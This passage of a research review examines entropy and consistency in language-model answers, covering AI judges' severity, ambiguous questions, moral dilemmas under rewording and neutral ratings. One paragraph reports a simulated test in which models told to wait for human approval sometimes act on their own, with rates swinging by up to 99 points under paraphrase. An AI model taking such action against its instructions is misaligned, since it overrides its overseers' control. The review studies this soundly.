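| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.730 | 0.693 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.640 | 0.498 | 0.654 |
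| LLMEval² (mixed prompts) | 0.523 | 0.553 | 0.546 | 0.603 | 0.632 |

Predictive entropy did better than vote entropy on all five sets, so it is usually the better choice when the judges' probabilities are available. SCUR had the highest average on every set, but its lead over predictive entropy was less than 0.01 on HaluEval and MMLU. The LLMEval² results are much less certain because each test used only 40 items.

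The panel made many errors even when vote entropy was low. On Chatbot Arena, its majority differed from the human preference in 34% of all cases and in 25% of the half with the lowest vote entropy. The error rate was 23% when the half was chosen by predictive entropy instead, and 20% when it was chosen by SCUR. People may also disagree on some of these cases.

SCUR also had the highest average AUROC on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. For one Chatbot Arena item, the panel unanimously chose the answer that the human rater had rejected. The vote entropy was 0, but the item's SCUR risk score was 0.967 out of 1 because the judges' probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

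### Repeatable scores and severity

A more repeatable judge can be less accurate. In the study by Stadler and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 1.00 across repeated runs without examples or step-by-step reasoning, but only 59% of its scores matched the experts'. Mistral Large had a kappa of 0.66, but 76% of its scores matched.

One cause of repeatable error is severity, a judge's tendency to give lower scores than other raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 points above them for Llama 3.3 70B. Severity does not affect entropy, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the frequencies unchanged. It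 also does not affect correlation with human scores, which was similar for all 12 judges, from 0.47 to 0.56.

Sunkavalli divided the variance in the scores as follows:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and topics | 60.2% |
| Overall severity of the judges | 16.7% |
| Judges' differing views of particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

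Running one judge again reduces only the variation between that judge's own runs. The underlying variances imply that a single score from a randomly chosen judge typically differs by 98 points from the average of many such judges. Averaging an unlimited number of runs from that judge would reduce this difference to 88 points, while averaging one run from each of five judges would reduce it to 44.

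Even that average could be too severe, since 11 of the 12 judges gave lower scores than the human markers. But the human scores are an uncertain standard, because they came from online practice platforms with only one set of marks per essay. In a second collection, of English essays, two trained raters scored each essay. The raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

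Setting the temperature to 0 made the judges' scores more repeatable but changed their averages by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Correcting a judge's severity requires essays that humans have also scored. Using 100 such essays to estimate each judge's average difference from the human scores, then subtracting it from that judge's scores, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The correction may need repeating when the model changes, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

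## High entropy on disputed or many-answer questions

A model's answers can vary even if it knows everything relevant, because some questions have several right answers, some have more than one reasonable reading, and some are disputed among informed people. More knowledge would remove reducible uncertainty, often called epistemic, but not irreducible uncertainty, often called aleatoric, which comes from the question itself. This uncertainty is irreducible only for the question as asked, since a user can remove an ambiguity by explaining what they meant.

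### Two models with the same entropy

Suppose a model responds to "Name a moon of Jupiter" with Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto equally often. A second model responds with Io, Titan, Triton and Phobos equally often, but the last three orbit Saturn, Neptune and Mars. Both models' answers have an entropy of 2 bits, although the first model is always right and the second is right a quarter of the time.

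With an answer key, the identity for pooled entropy can separate the two cases. Sorting the answers into right and wrong ones gives:

| Source of entropy (bits) | Informed model | Uninformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Split between right and wrong answers | 0 | 0.81 |
| Variety among right answers | 2.00 | 0 |
| Variety among wrong answers | 0 | 1.19 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without the key, the two models' frequencies are identical. A third model might know all the moons but answer "Europa" every time, with an entropy of 0. On questions like this, entropy depends on how a model chooses among right answers as well as on what it knows.

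### MAQA, an early test

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, tested whether uncertainty measures still predict errors when questions have several right answers. Their set has 2,042 such questions, of which 642 are on world knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. They compared the results with those on similar questions that have one answer.

One measure was token entropy at the start of each answer. The other was the agreement between five replies to the same question. The average AUROC values were:

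| Measure | Questions | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (six models) | All | 0.664 | 0.612 |
| Token entropy (six models) | World knowledge | 0.749 | 0.682 |
| Agreement between replies (five models) | All | 0.787 | 0.781 |
| Agreement between replies (five models) | World knowledge | 0.810 | 0.788 |

Token entropy became less useful, while agreement between replies hardly changed on average. But the results varied widely between models. On world knowledge, the AUROC for agreement fell from 0.816 to 0.621 for Qwen1.5 7B but rose from 0.758 to 0.850 for Mistral 7B.

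Agreement between replies probably remained a useful measure of reliability on MAQA because its questions ask for all the right answers. For example, one question asks who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. A model that can name all three judges can list them in every reply, so its replies agree. If the question asked for only one judge, the same model might give three different answers. Having several right answers still affects token entropy, because any of the names could come first. Yang and colleagues found that the probability of the top token fell as the number of right answers rose, while the combined probability of the top five tokens stayed about the same.

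These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 and 2024. They also don't show how well agreement between replies indicates reliability on questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a moon of Jupiter".

### Ambiguity and the prediction of errors

Ambiguous questions pose a related problem. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has at least two defensible answers, 256 in total or 21 before the game stops getting harder. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether semantic entropy and five other measures predict errors on such questions. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and accepted any answer that was correct under any listed reading.

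On clear questions, errors were few when entropy was low and many when it was high, but on ambiguous questions the error rate was similar at low and high entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that measures based on answer consistency are guaranteed to track a model's ignorance only if the question has no irreducible uncertainty.

To correct for ambiguity, the researchers trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. They scored the results by the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if refusing the most uncertain questions works no better than refusing at random, and 1 if the system refuses every wrong answer before any right one. For semantic entropy with Qwen3 14B, the ratios were:

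| Question set | Entropy alone | With ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (many ambiguous questions) | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| TriviaQA (mostly clear questions) | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| NCQA (yes-or-no questions, some with conflicting evidence) | 0.086 | 0.968 | 0.533 |

AmbigQA is harder than TriviaQA as well as more ambiguous, so ambiguity does not explain the whole difference between them. The jump to 0.968 on NCQA is largely an artefact of the grading. The reported accuracies imply that 82 of the 100 test questions were disputed, and either "yes" or "no" counted as right on those. All eight of the model's errors were therefore among the other 18 questions, so knowing which questions were disputed was enough to narrow down where the errors were.

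Predicted ambiguity helped more than the actual labels on the two larger sets, which is odd if the benefit comes from knowing about ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But their ambiguity predictor takes uncertainty measures as its input, so its output may also help identify errors unrelated to ambiguity. On TriviaQA, it separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.62, yet using it raised the ratio by 0.118. The gains of 0.03 to 0.05 with the labels are a safer estimate of what knowing about ambiguity adds. Even these may be slightly too high, because for the two larger sets the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results.

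### Vague medical questions

Ambiguity doesn't always make answers vary, so high entropy is not a dependable sign that a question needs clarifying. It gives little warning of ambiguity in medical questions, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Mind the Ambiguity*. They had GPT-4o rewrite clear medical questions to leave out details, use vaguer words or include mild contradictions, then checked whether uncertainty measures were higher for the rewritten questions than for the originals.

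Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.62 for this task across three question sets and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A vague question may not raise entropy because the model settles on one reading and answers it consistently, as Yang and colleagues observed with ambiguous questions. A clear question can also have high entropy if the model doesn't know the answer.

Entropy barely reflected the vagueness of the questions, but clearer wording improved the answers. Liu and colleagues trained a probe to recognise vague questions from a model's hidden states, then replaced each question the probe flagged with the clear original. This raised accuracy by 9.48 percentage points on average, and from 48.6% to 59.4% for Qwen2.5 7B on one set.

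That improvement is close to a best case, because the replacement supplied exactly the details the question needed, which a real patient might not know or think to mention. The probe's AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 may also be too high. GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions, so the probe could partly be detecting that model's style. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise a similar concern about an earlier study that compared original questions with rewritten ones.

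### Clarifying the question and measuring what remains

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without an answer key. The method generates several clarifications of the question, each settling on one reading, and has the model answer each clarified version. It then calculates the entropy of the answers to each version and subtracts the average from the entropy of all the answers pooled together. The difference is the part of the uncertainty due to ambiguity.

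Suppose a model's pooled answers to the Pac-Man question are half "256" and half "21", which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If it always answers "256" when asked for the total and "21" when asked where the difficulty levels off, no entropy remains after clarification, and the whole bit is due to ambiguity. If it still gives each answer half the time under each reading, the whole bit remains and reflects the model's uncertainty about which number answers which question.

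The method attributes any entropy that remains after clarification to the model's ignorance, which assumes that ambiguity is the only source of irreducible uncertainty. This assumption fails for "Name a moon of Jupiter", which is already clear but has many correct answers, so the method would count the informed model's 2 bits of entropy as ignorance. Yang and colleagues make the same objection with a question about renewable energy sources. The result also depends on whether the clarifications cover the readings users have in mind and whether the model follows the clarifications.

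For questions with several right answers, a better follow-up is to ask for a complete list, as MAQA does, or to check each sampled answer separately with a question such as "Is Titan a moon of Jupiter?" The informed model should confirm all four of its answers. The uninformed one may reject some of its own, although it will confirm any mistake it makes consistently.

### Entropy and disagreement between graders

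For essays, emotions and summaries, there is often no answer key, only ratings by several people. If a model's entropy were high on the same items people disagree on, it could show which items need another reviewer. Whether entropy matches human disagreement is a separate question from whether an AI judge repeats its own scores.

*Towards Transparent AI Grading* (Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 2,750 short answers by school students, each scored by two people. For each answer, GPT-4 wrote six brief explanations of the score the answer deserved. The researchers grouped the explanations by mutual entailment and calculated their entropy. This entropy measures how much the model's reasons varied, which can differ from how much its scores varied.

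The correlation between this entropy and the gap between the two human scores was 0.172. It fell to 0.160 after adjusting for the answer's length and average score, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variance. Using entropy to identify answers with large gaps gave an AUROC of 0.598. The correlation varied by subject, from almost exactly zero in science and English language arts to about 0.21 in biology and English.

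In individual cases, the entropy of the model's explanations did not always match the level of disagreement among graders. The graders fully agreed about one answer comparing koalas and pandas with pythons, but the model's explanations had an entropy of 1.33 nats (1.92 bits). One explanation was that the student had not mentioned pythons, and another was that the student had described diets without contrasting them. Both could justify the same low score. The graders disagreed about an answer on a plastics experiment, but the model's explanations all had the same meaning, so their entropy was 0.

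The measurements were also noisy. Two graders can agree by chance on an answer that a larger group would disagree about, and six explanations give only a rough estimate of entropy. This noise tends to lower the correlation, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.160.

### Emotion labels

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had more human ratings per item and used newer models. It took 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 categories, such as gratitude, annoyance or neutral. Four general models each labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. For each comment, the researchers calculated the entropy of the human labels and of each model's labels, then compared how the comments ranked by human entropy and by model entropy.

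| Model | Rank correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the human labels | 0.471 |

The general models' entropy was only weakly related to human disagreement, and the two commercial models did no better than the two small open ones. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, did about twice as well after training on labels from the same collection. Learning how people label these comments seems to matter more than general ability.

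Even the weak correlations may not come mainly from variation between replies. GPT-5.4-mini had a correlation of 0.216 at a temperature of 0, where its replies should hardly vary, and 0.209 at a temperature of 1. This is probably because one reply could list several emotions. If every reply labels a comment both "joy" and "surprise", the entropy is 1 bit even though the model never changes its answer.

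Inoshita and colleagues warn that sampling repeatedly from a model differs from asking several people. People disagree because they have different backgrounds and read the context differently. Repeated sampling draws from one model's answer distribution, which may not reflect those differences.

### Summary ratings

*BayesJudge* reports a stronger correlation, 0.404, for comparisons between pairs of summaries. Eight people had rated the summaries, three of them experts and five of them crowd workers, and GPT-4o-mini compared each pair in both orders. A statistical model combined this evidence into probabilities that the first summary was better, that the second was better, or that they tied. The researchers sorted 1,000 pairs into five equal bands by the entropy of these probabilities. The table gives entropy in nats, with a maximum of 1.10:

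| Band | Entropy of the combined verdict | Average entropy of the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Second | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Fourth | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Highest | 0.99 to 1.10 | 0.84 |

Low entropy identified pairs on which people mostly agreed, but above the lowest band, the exact value indicated little about how much they disagreed. People disagreed slightly more in the second band than in the third or fourth, and the differences between the upper four bands were smaller than the standard deviations within the bands (0.21 to 0.33).

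The combined verdict was calculated partly from the human labels, so some correlation with human disagreement is built in. The 0.404 correlation therefore does not measure how well an AI judge's own spread predicts that disagreement.

### Asking about disagreement directly

A model may be able to predict that people would disagree about an item even when its own repeated answers don't reflect that disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared asking a model what share of people would apply a label, such as "hate speech", with asking it ten times for the most likely human label and using the frequency of each answer. The stated share tracked human disagreement better in 95% of comparisons, but the repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority's label.

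Models trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer did worse than ordinary chat models on disputed items. They predicted the split of human answers more closely in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues point out that such training rewards reaching a single answer, whereas these tasks allow several valid views.

Disagreement between different models may be a better guide to which questions people dispute than variation in one model's repeated answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that also divided the three researchers. When the researchers clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement improved among the people and between people and models. Clearer instructions can therefore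 remove some disagreement that looks irreducible.

### What high entropy justifies

High entropy is a good reason to find out why the answers vary, but it does not justify rejecting them all as wrong. A system that refused every question whose answers had an entropy above 1 bit would reject the four moons that the informed model named correctly.

High entropy on a rated item also does not show that people would disagree about it. Entropy's correlations with human disagreement are 0.16 to 0.24, so it can help a little in choosing which items to review first, but many disputed items will have low entropy. Asking the model directly or comparing several models is likely to work better for finding disputed items. Testing these methods on a small set of items with several human ratings each can show which one works for the task.

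### When averaging hides disagreement

Averaging repeated scores works well if they scatter around one value. But if a judge gives an essay a 2 under one reading of the rubric and a 4 under another, the average is 3, a score that neither reading supports. The same happens when researchers combine several people's ratings into one "correct" label.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show how such labels can distort tests of AI judges. They re-examined ratings of software work, including commit messages, the short notes that explain a change to a program. Six people had rated how well each message described the change. Their overall agreement was 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the 45% of messages where the ratings differed by two or more points, it was 0.24.

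Selecting disputed items can make an AI judge look better than human raters. On 68 summaries of Python code that had received three different human scores, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median score was 0.41, while the raters' agreement with one another was −0.02. When the researchers replaced the AI judge with a human rater and used the other raters' scores to select disputed items, that rater appeared to have a similar lead. Selecting items on which certain raters disagree guarantees low agreement among those raters, so anyone whose scores weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison.

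He and colleagues therefore compared the judges with individual people who were scored against the same kind of combined label. Across all items, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored below this human baseline on every criterion. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with one another, but their tasks were yes-or-no classifications, which leave less room for differences than ratings on a five-point scale. Keeping the individual ratings lets researchers check results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't.

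## Moral choices asked in several wordings

A model may divide its answers to a moral dilemma evenly because it has no firm preference, or because a small change in wording reverses its choice. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) presents a survey that separates these two cases. The survey gave 28 models short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The right choice is clear in 687 scenarios, such as whether a driver should wait for a pedestrian or hit them, and unclear in another 680, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

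Two of the tested models, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, wrote most of the scenarios, basing them on ten moral rules such as "do not kill" and "do not cheat". Three annotators judged each scenario for the clear set, and the researchers kept those in which a majority thought one action was clearly better. For the unclear set, the researchers relied on their own judgement, so the label "unclear" is not evidence that people disagree about those scenarios.

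### From replies to a pooled probability

The researchers asked about each scenario in six wordings, combining three templates with two orders of the actions. They asked the model to answer with the letter A or B in one template, to repeat the action it preferred in another, and to answer yes or no to whether it preferred one action to the other in the third. At a temperature of 1, they sampled ten replies per wording for unclear scenarios and five for clear ones, starting a new conversation each time.

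Software then matched each reply to an action by looking first for an exact match with an allowed answer, then for a known variant, and finally for matching word stems. The researchers left out replies that matched neither action. If a wording produced no valid reply, they gave each action a probability of 0.5, so a model that always refused looks the same as one that chose each action half the time.

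Let p(a | z) be the share of valid replies under wording z that choose action a. The paper's four measures for a scenario are then:

pooled probability: p̄(a) = (1/6) Σ p(a | z), summed over the wordings

pooled entropy: H = −Σ p̄(a) log₂ p̄(a), summed over the actions

average entropy within wordings: W = (1/6) Σ H(z), summed over the wordings

consistency across wordings: C = 1 − (1/6) Σ KL(z), summed over the wordings

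Here H(z) is the entropy of the replies under wording z. KL(z), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far those replies are from the pooled replies. It equals the sum over actions of p(a | z) log₂ (p(a | z) / p̄(a)). The paper's names for the four measures are marginal action likelihood, marginal action entropy, QF-E and QF-C.

The average of KL(z) is the part of the pooled entropy due to differences between wordings, so H = W + (1 − C), where H is the pooled entropy, W is the average entropy within wordings, and 1 − C is the average of KL(z). For example, if a model chooses the first action 10, 10, 9, 9, 4 and 0 times out of ten under the six wordings, its pooled probability of choosing that action is 0.70 and its pooled entropy is 0.88 bits. Variation within wordings accounts for 0.32 bits and differences between wordings account for the other 0.56, so C is 0.44.

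Small-sample bias lowers C slightly. A model that is evenly split under all six wordings should have a C of 1, but its C averages about 0.94 with ten replies per wording and 0.86 with five. This bias is too small to explain the large inconsistencies in the survey, since the researchers called a model inconsistent only if C was below 0.6.

### Two models with 1 bit of entropy

Two imaginary models show why the pooled entropy is not enough. Both answer the same dilemma under two wordings, equally often.

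| | Undecided model | Wording-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A under wording 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Chooses A under wording 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Pooled probability of A | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy within wordings | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Entropy due to wording | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Consistency (C) | 1 | 0 |

Only the first model is consistently undecided, because it chooses A 50% of the time under either wording. The second model's 50% is an average that fits neither wording and depends on how often the researcher uses each. If three quarters of the questions used wording 1, the first model would still have 1 bit of pooled entropy, but the second would choose A 75% of the time and have 0.81 bits. Scherrer and colleagues gave all wordings equal weight. They point out that the weighting affects the results and that nobody knows how a typical user would phrase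 such questions.

Position bias can produce the second pattern without any moral preference if the two wordings list the actions in opposite orders.

Stable indecision doesn't show that a model has weighed the arguments, because a coin toss would produce the same figures. The clear scenarios provide a check, since if a model is also evenly split over whether to hit a pedestrian, its indecision on harder questions isn't evidence that those questions are difficult.

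### What the 2023 models chose

Most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in unclear ones. The exceptions in clear scenarios often involved sport or games. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck, or take a shortcut in a marathon.

Six of the smallest models had unusually high pooled entropy even in clear scenarios. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were fairly certain under each wording but changed their choices when the template or the order of the actions changed. Google's flan-t5-small and two small models from the BigScience project were uncertain under every wording. Pooled entropy alone would not have separated these two groups, which resemble the two imaginary models.

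Seven models, most of them large commercial ones, had clearer preferences in the unclear scenarios, with an average pooled entropy of 0.7 bits. Scherrer and colleagues describe this as roughly an 80/20 split, but a model would have the same average if it gave the same answer every time in 30% of the scenarios and split evenly in the rest. The average therefore doesn't show how consistent the answers were in a typical scenario.

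Four of the seven models (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) also tended to prefer the same actions. The correlation between their pooled probabilities was at least 0.75 for every pair. For example, all four chose not to help the terminally ill mother die. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences led to these preferences, but they could not test this because the models also differed in size and training data.

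### Repeated runs and rewording in newer models

Later models usually repeat their choice when the prompt stays the same. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) asked four models about each moral or subjective scenario six times and found them generally consistent, with OpenAI's o3 the most variable. It repeated a single prompt, so what it calls marginal action entropy covers only variation within one wording. Ratings leave more room for variation than choices between two actions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered rating questions about healthcare decisions ten times each. The most common rating made up a median of 63% to 84% of the replies, depending on the question.

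The most detailed study of repeated runs and rewording is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). It used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. For 200 of the conflicts, the researchers sampled 15 verdicts at a temperature of 0.4 and calculated their normalised entropy.

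They also changed the prompts in several ways and counted how often the verdict differed from the original one:

| Model | Normalised entropy | Three identical runs disagree | Verdict changes with narrator's point of view | Verdict changes when instructions move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 9.8% | 30.2% | 21.0% |
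| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 27.0% | 19.0% |

The last column shows how often verdicts changed when the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which normally holds a developer's instructions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest entropy but changed its verdict most often, although this comparison used only 100 texts. A model with low entropy under one prompt may therefore still give a different verdict under another.

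Within each model, however, entropy helped predict which verdicts would change. Its correlation with the share of changed verdicts ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, with entropy calculated from separate runs to avoid counting the same noise twice. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54% of cases, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

The effect of rewording depends on what changes. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or altering an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as would change if the same wording were run again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because readers can draw different conclusions from a first-person account and a neutral description of the same events.

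A few newer results come close to the wording-dependent model. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine leading models control of simulated tasks. In one, the model detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for approval before acting. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each task and ran each one 100 times at several levels of severity. In the most extreme case, paraphrasing alone changed the rate at which a model took an action by 99 percentage points. If the rates were 0% and 99%, the model's choices across the two wordings combined would have an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, of which 0.96 bits would be due to wording.

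Libert and colleagues measure this instability by the variance of the action rate across paraphrases. They subtract the variance expected from sampling, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average rate and n is the number of runs per paraphrase. This avoids the small-sample bias in C.

Even text with no bearing on a dilemma can affect a model's choice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added such text to the scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues. In the unclear scenarios, the pooled probability of an action changed by 10% to 21% on average, depending on the model. The effect of wording also depends on the type of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), results from a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five versions of the prompt, while choices in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%.

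### Longer reasoning and the stability of opinions

Reasoning before answering could make a model's opinions more stable if it led the model to the same considerations each time, or less stable if each run followed a different line of argument.

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models opinion questions on 20 topics, five times each. The models answered directly, after writing out their reasoning, or after reviewing that reasoning. Answers ranged from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and the reliability score was 1 minus half the average difference between two answers to the same question. Reasoning lowered the score for nine of the ten models, though by no more than 0.04. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.92 to 0.90, so the average difference between two answers rose from about 0.32 to 0.40 of a step. Reviewing the reasoning usually lowered reliability further, most of all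 for the small Llama 3.2 3B, whose score fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

Those were ordinary chat models told to reason. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models with a built-in reasoning mode on 100 moral scenarios, with three replies per setting. Turning the mode on changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in up to 9% for the others. With or without reasoning, the models gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten paraphrased pairs.

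With reasoning, agreement between models hardly changed across all 100 scenarios. On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models without reasoning, the average number of pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But Madur selected those scenarios because the models had disagreed, so some increase would be likely even if reasoning had no effect.

Tests of different prompt formats also give little reason to expect that reasoning removes the effect of wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts across formats, slightly below the 22% to 28% for ordinary models. Verdicts were less stable when the reasoning included rechecking, probably because models recheck more often on difficult dilemmas.

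Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that step-by-step reasoning made models' stated values 10% to 14% less sensitive to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy in the prompt, but 13% more sensitive to descriptions of risk. Reasoning also changed the values themselves, with the largest increases for pleasure and achievement. So even where reasoning makes answers more stable, they may differ from those the model would have given without reasoning.

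### Whether low entropy on an open moral question is a fault

Libert and colleagues consider a choice close to 50/50 a fault, even when both actions are defensible. A model that decides at random may treat two people in identical situations in opposite ways. The model does not have to take a side, since they count always waiting for a human to decide as decisive. They also require the choice to stay the same when the wording changes, so the wording-dependent model would fail even though its answers have no entropy within either wording.

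In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that repeating one answer hides reasonable disagreement. They gave models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney and repeated the set 60 times. People in an earlier study chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The models departed from their own most common choice in only 0.2% to 6.2% of replies and rarely chose a coin flip when offered one.

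*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference between models and doctors. The researchers asked 12 models to choose between two medically reasonable recommendations in 50 cases, ten times each at a temperature of 1. The median entropy was 0 for 11 of the models and 0.855 bits across 25 physicians. A model's entropy was almost unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed about a case, with an average correlation of −0.005. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of the decisions of the three models tested, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original text, so wording does not explain the models' consistency.

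As with emotion labels, repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from many people. Each physician answered each case once, so the study doesn't show how often physicians would change their answers if asked again. The repeated answers of a person with a settled moral view would also have an entropy near 0, even on a question that divides the profession.

Random variation would also be a poor way to tell users about disagreement, since someone who asks once sees only one answer. A written explanation can do this better. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, models usually mentioned values on both sides of a case and then gave the same recommendation as before. The entropy of their final choices does not measure whether they mentioned both sides.

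When a model advises one person, low entropy on an open question is not a fault in itself, provided the model makes the same choice when the question is reworded and its reply explains the other side. Low entropy is a greater concern when one model advises many people, because all of them may receive the same contested recommendation. Chandak and colleagues found that different models had different priorities, so asking a second model may produce a different opinion when rerunning the first would not.

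Low entropy is clearly an error when the purpose is to reproduce the range of human answers. Dickerson and colleagues reduced this error by training models on a small number of human decisions. The trained models expressed indecision more often but did not fully match the human pattern.

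## Neutral ratings and refusals that look reliable

If a model gives every item the middle rating, or declines every question, the entropy of its replies is 0. The replies are perfectly repeatable but may contain no judgement. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports an extreme case in which GPT-4o was asked to compare the value of human lives in different countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose the midpoint for 100% of the pairs. Without the midpoint, it favoured some countries over others.

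A neutral rating can be a considered answer or a way to avoid taking a position, and entropy does not distinguish the two.

### The midpoint and the forced choice

Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o every pair of 11 countries in both orders, three times each, at a temperature of 1, for 330 replies per scale. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country. On the five-point scale, every country scored exactly 0.50. After 330 identical replies, the average chance of any other reply is below 1%, at 95% confidence. On the four-point scale, where every option favours one country or the other, an order of preference appeared.

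The experiment was a response to Mazeika and colleagues, who had made models choose between two outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and those above lives in the United States, and took this as evidence of deeply ingrained biases.

Khan and colleagues argue that the forced format largely created the preference. In other experiments, they asked five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or the option's text. The average answers often moved by more than 0.114 on the 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation between countries' human answers. Chance would also produce some ranking. If GPT-4o had picked randomly between the two mildest options on the four-point scale, the highest and lowest countries would still differ by about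 0.07 on average.

Alternatively, the midpoint may have hidden a preference GPT-4o already had. Position bias can't explain the ranking, because a model that always favours the first country named would give every country an average of 0.50 across both orders. Mazeika and colleagues also found unequal values with a different forced format, so the four-point scale is unlikely to be the only cause.

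The experiment can't show which reading is right. A more direct test would repeat the forced choice many times in several wordings and check whether GPT-4o picks the same country each time. Even if it did, both findings would still hold, since GPT-4o would have a tendency that it follows only when it has to choose. That tendency matters for a system that must choose, such as one that ranks requests for aid, and much less for a chatbot that can answer that all lives count equally.

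### Neutral replies from 24 models

Other models also choose neutral options, as GPT-4o does. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values from a list of 16, including truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends", between 48.2% and 100% of replies were neutral, depending on the model. The study used deterministic decoding, so these figures describe how replies differed from item to item, not whether a model would give the same reply again.

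The researchers also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflict, and ranked the values by which ones won. They compared this ranking with the one from the direct comparisons, leaving out neutral replies. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when both the comparisons and the dilemmas forced a choice, and about 0.7 when only the comparisons allowed neutral replies.

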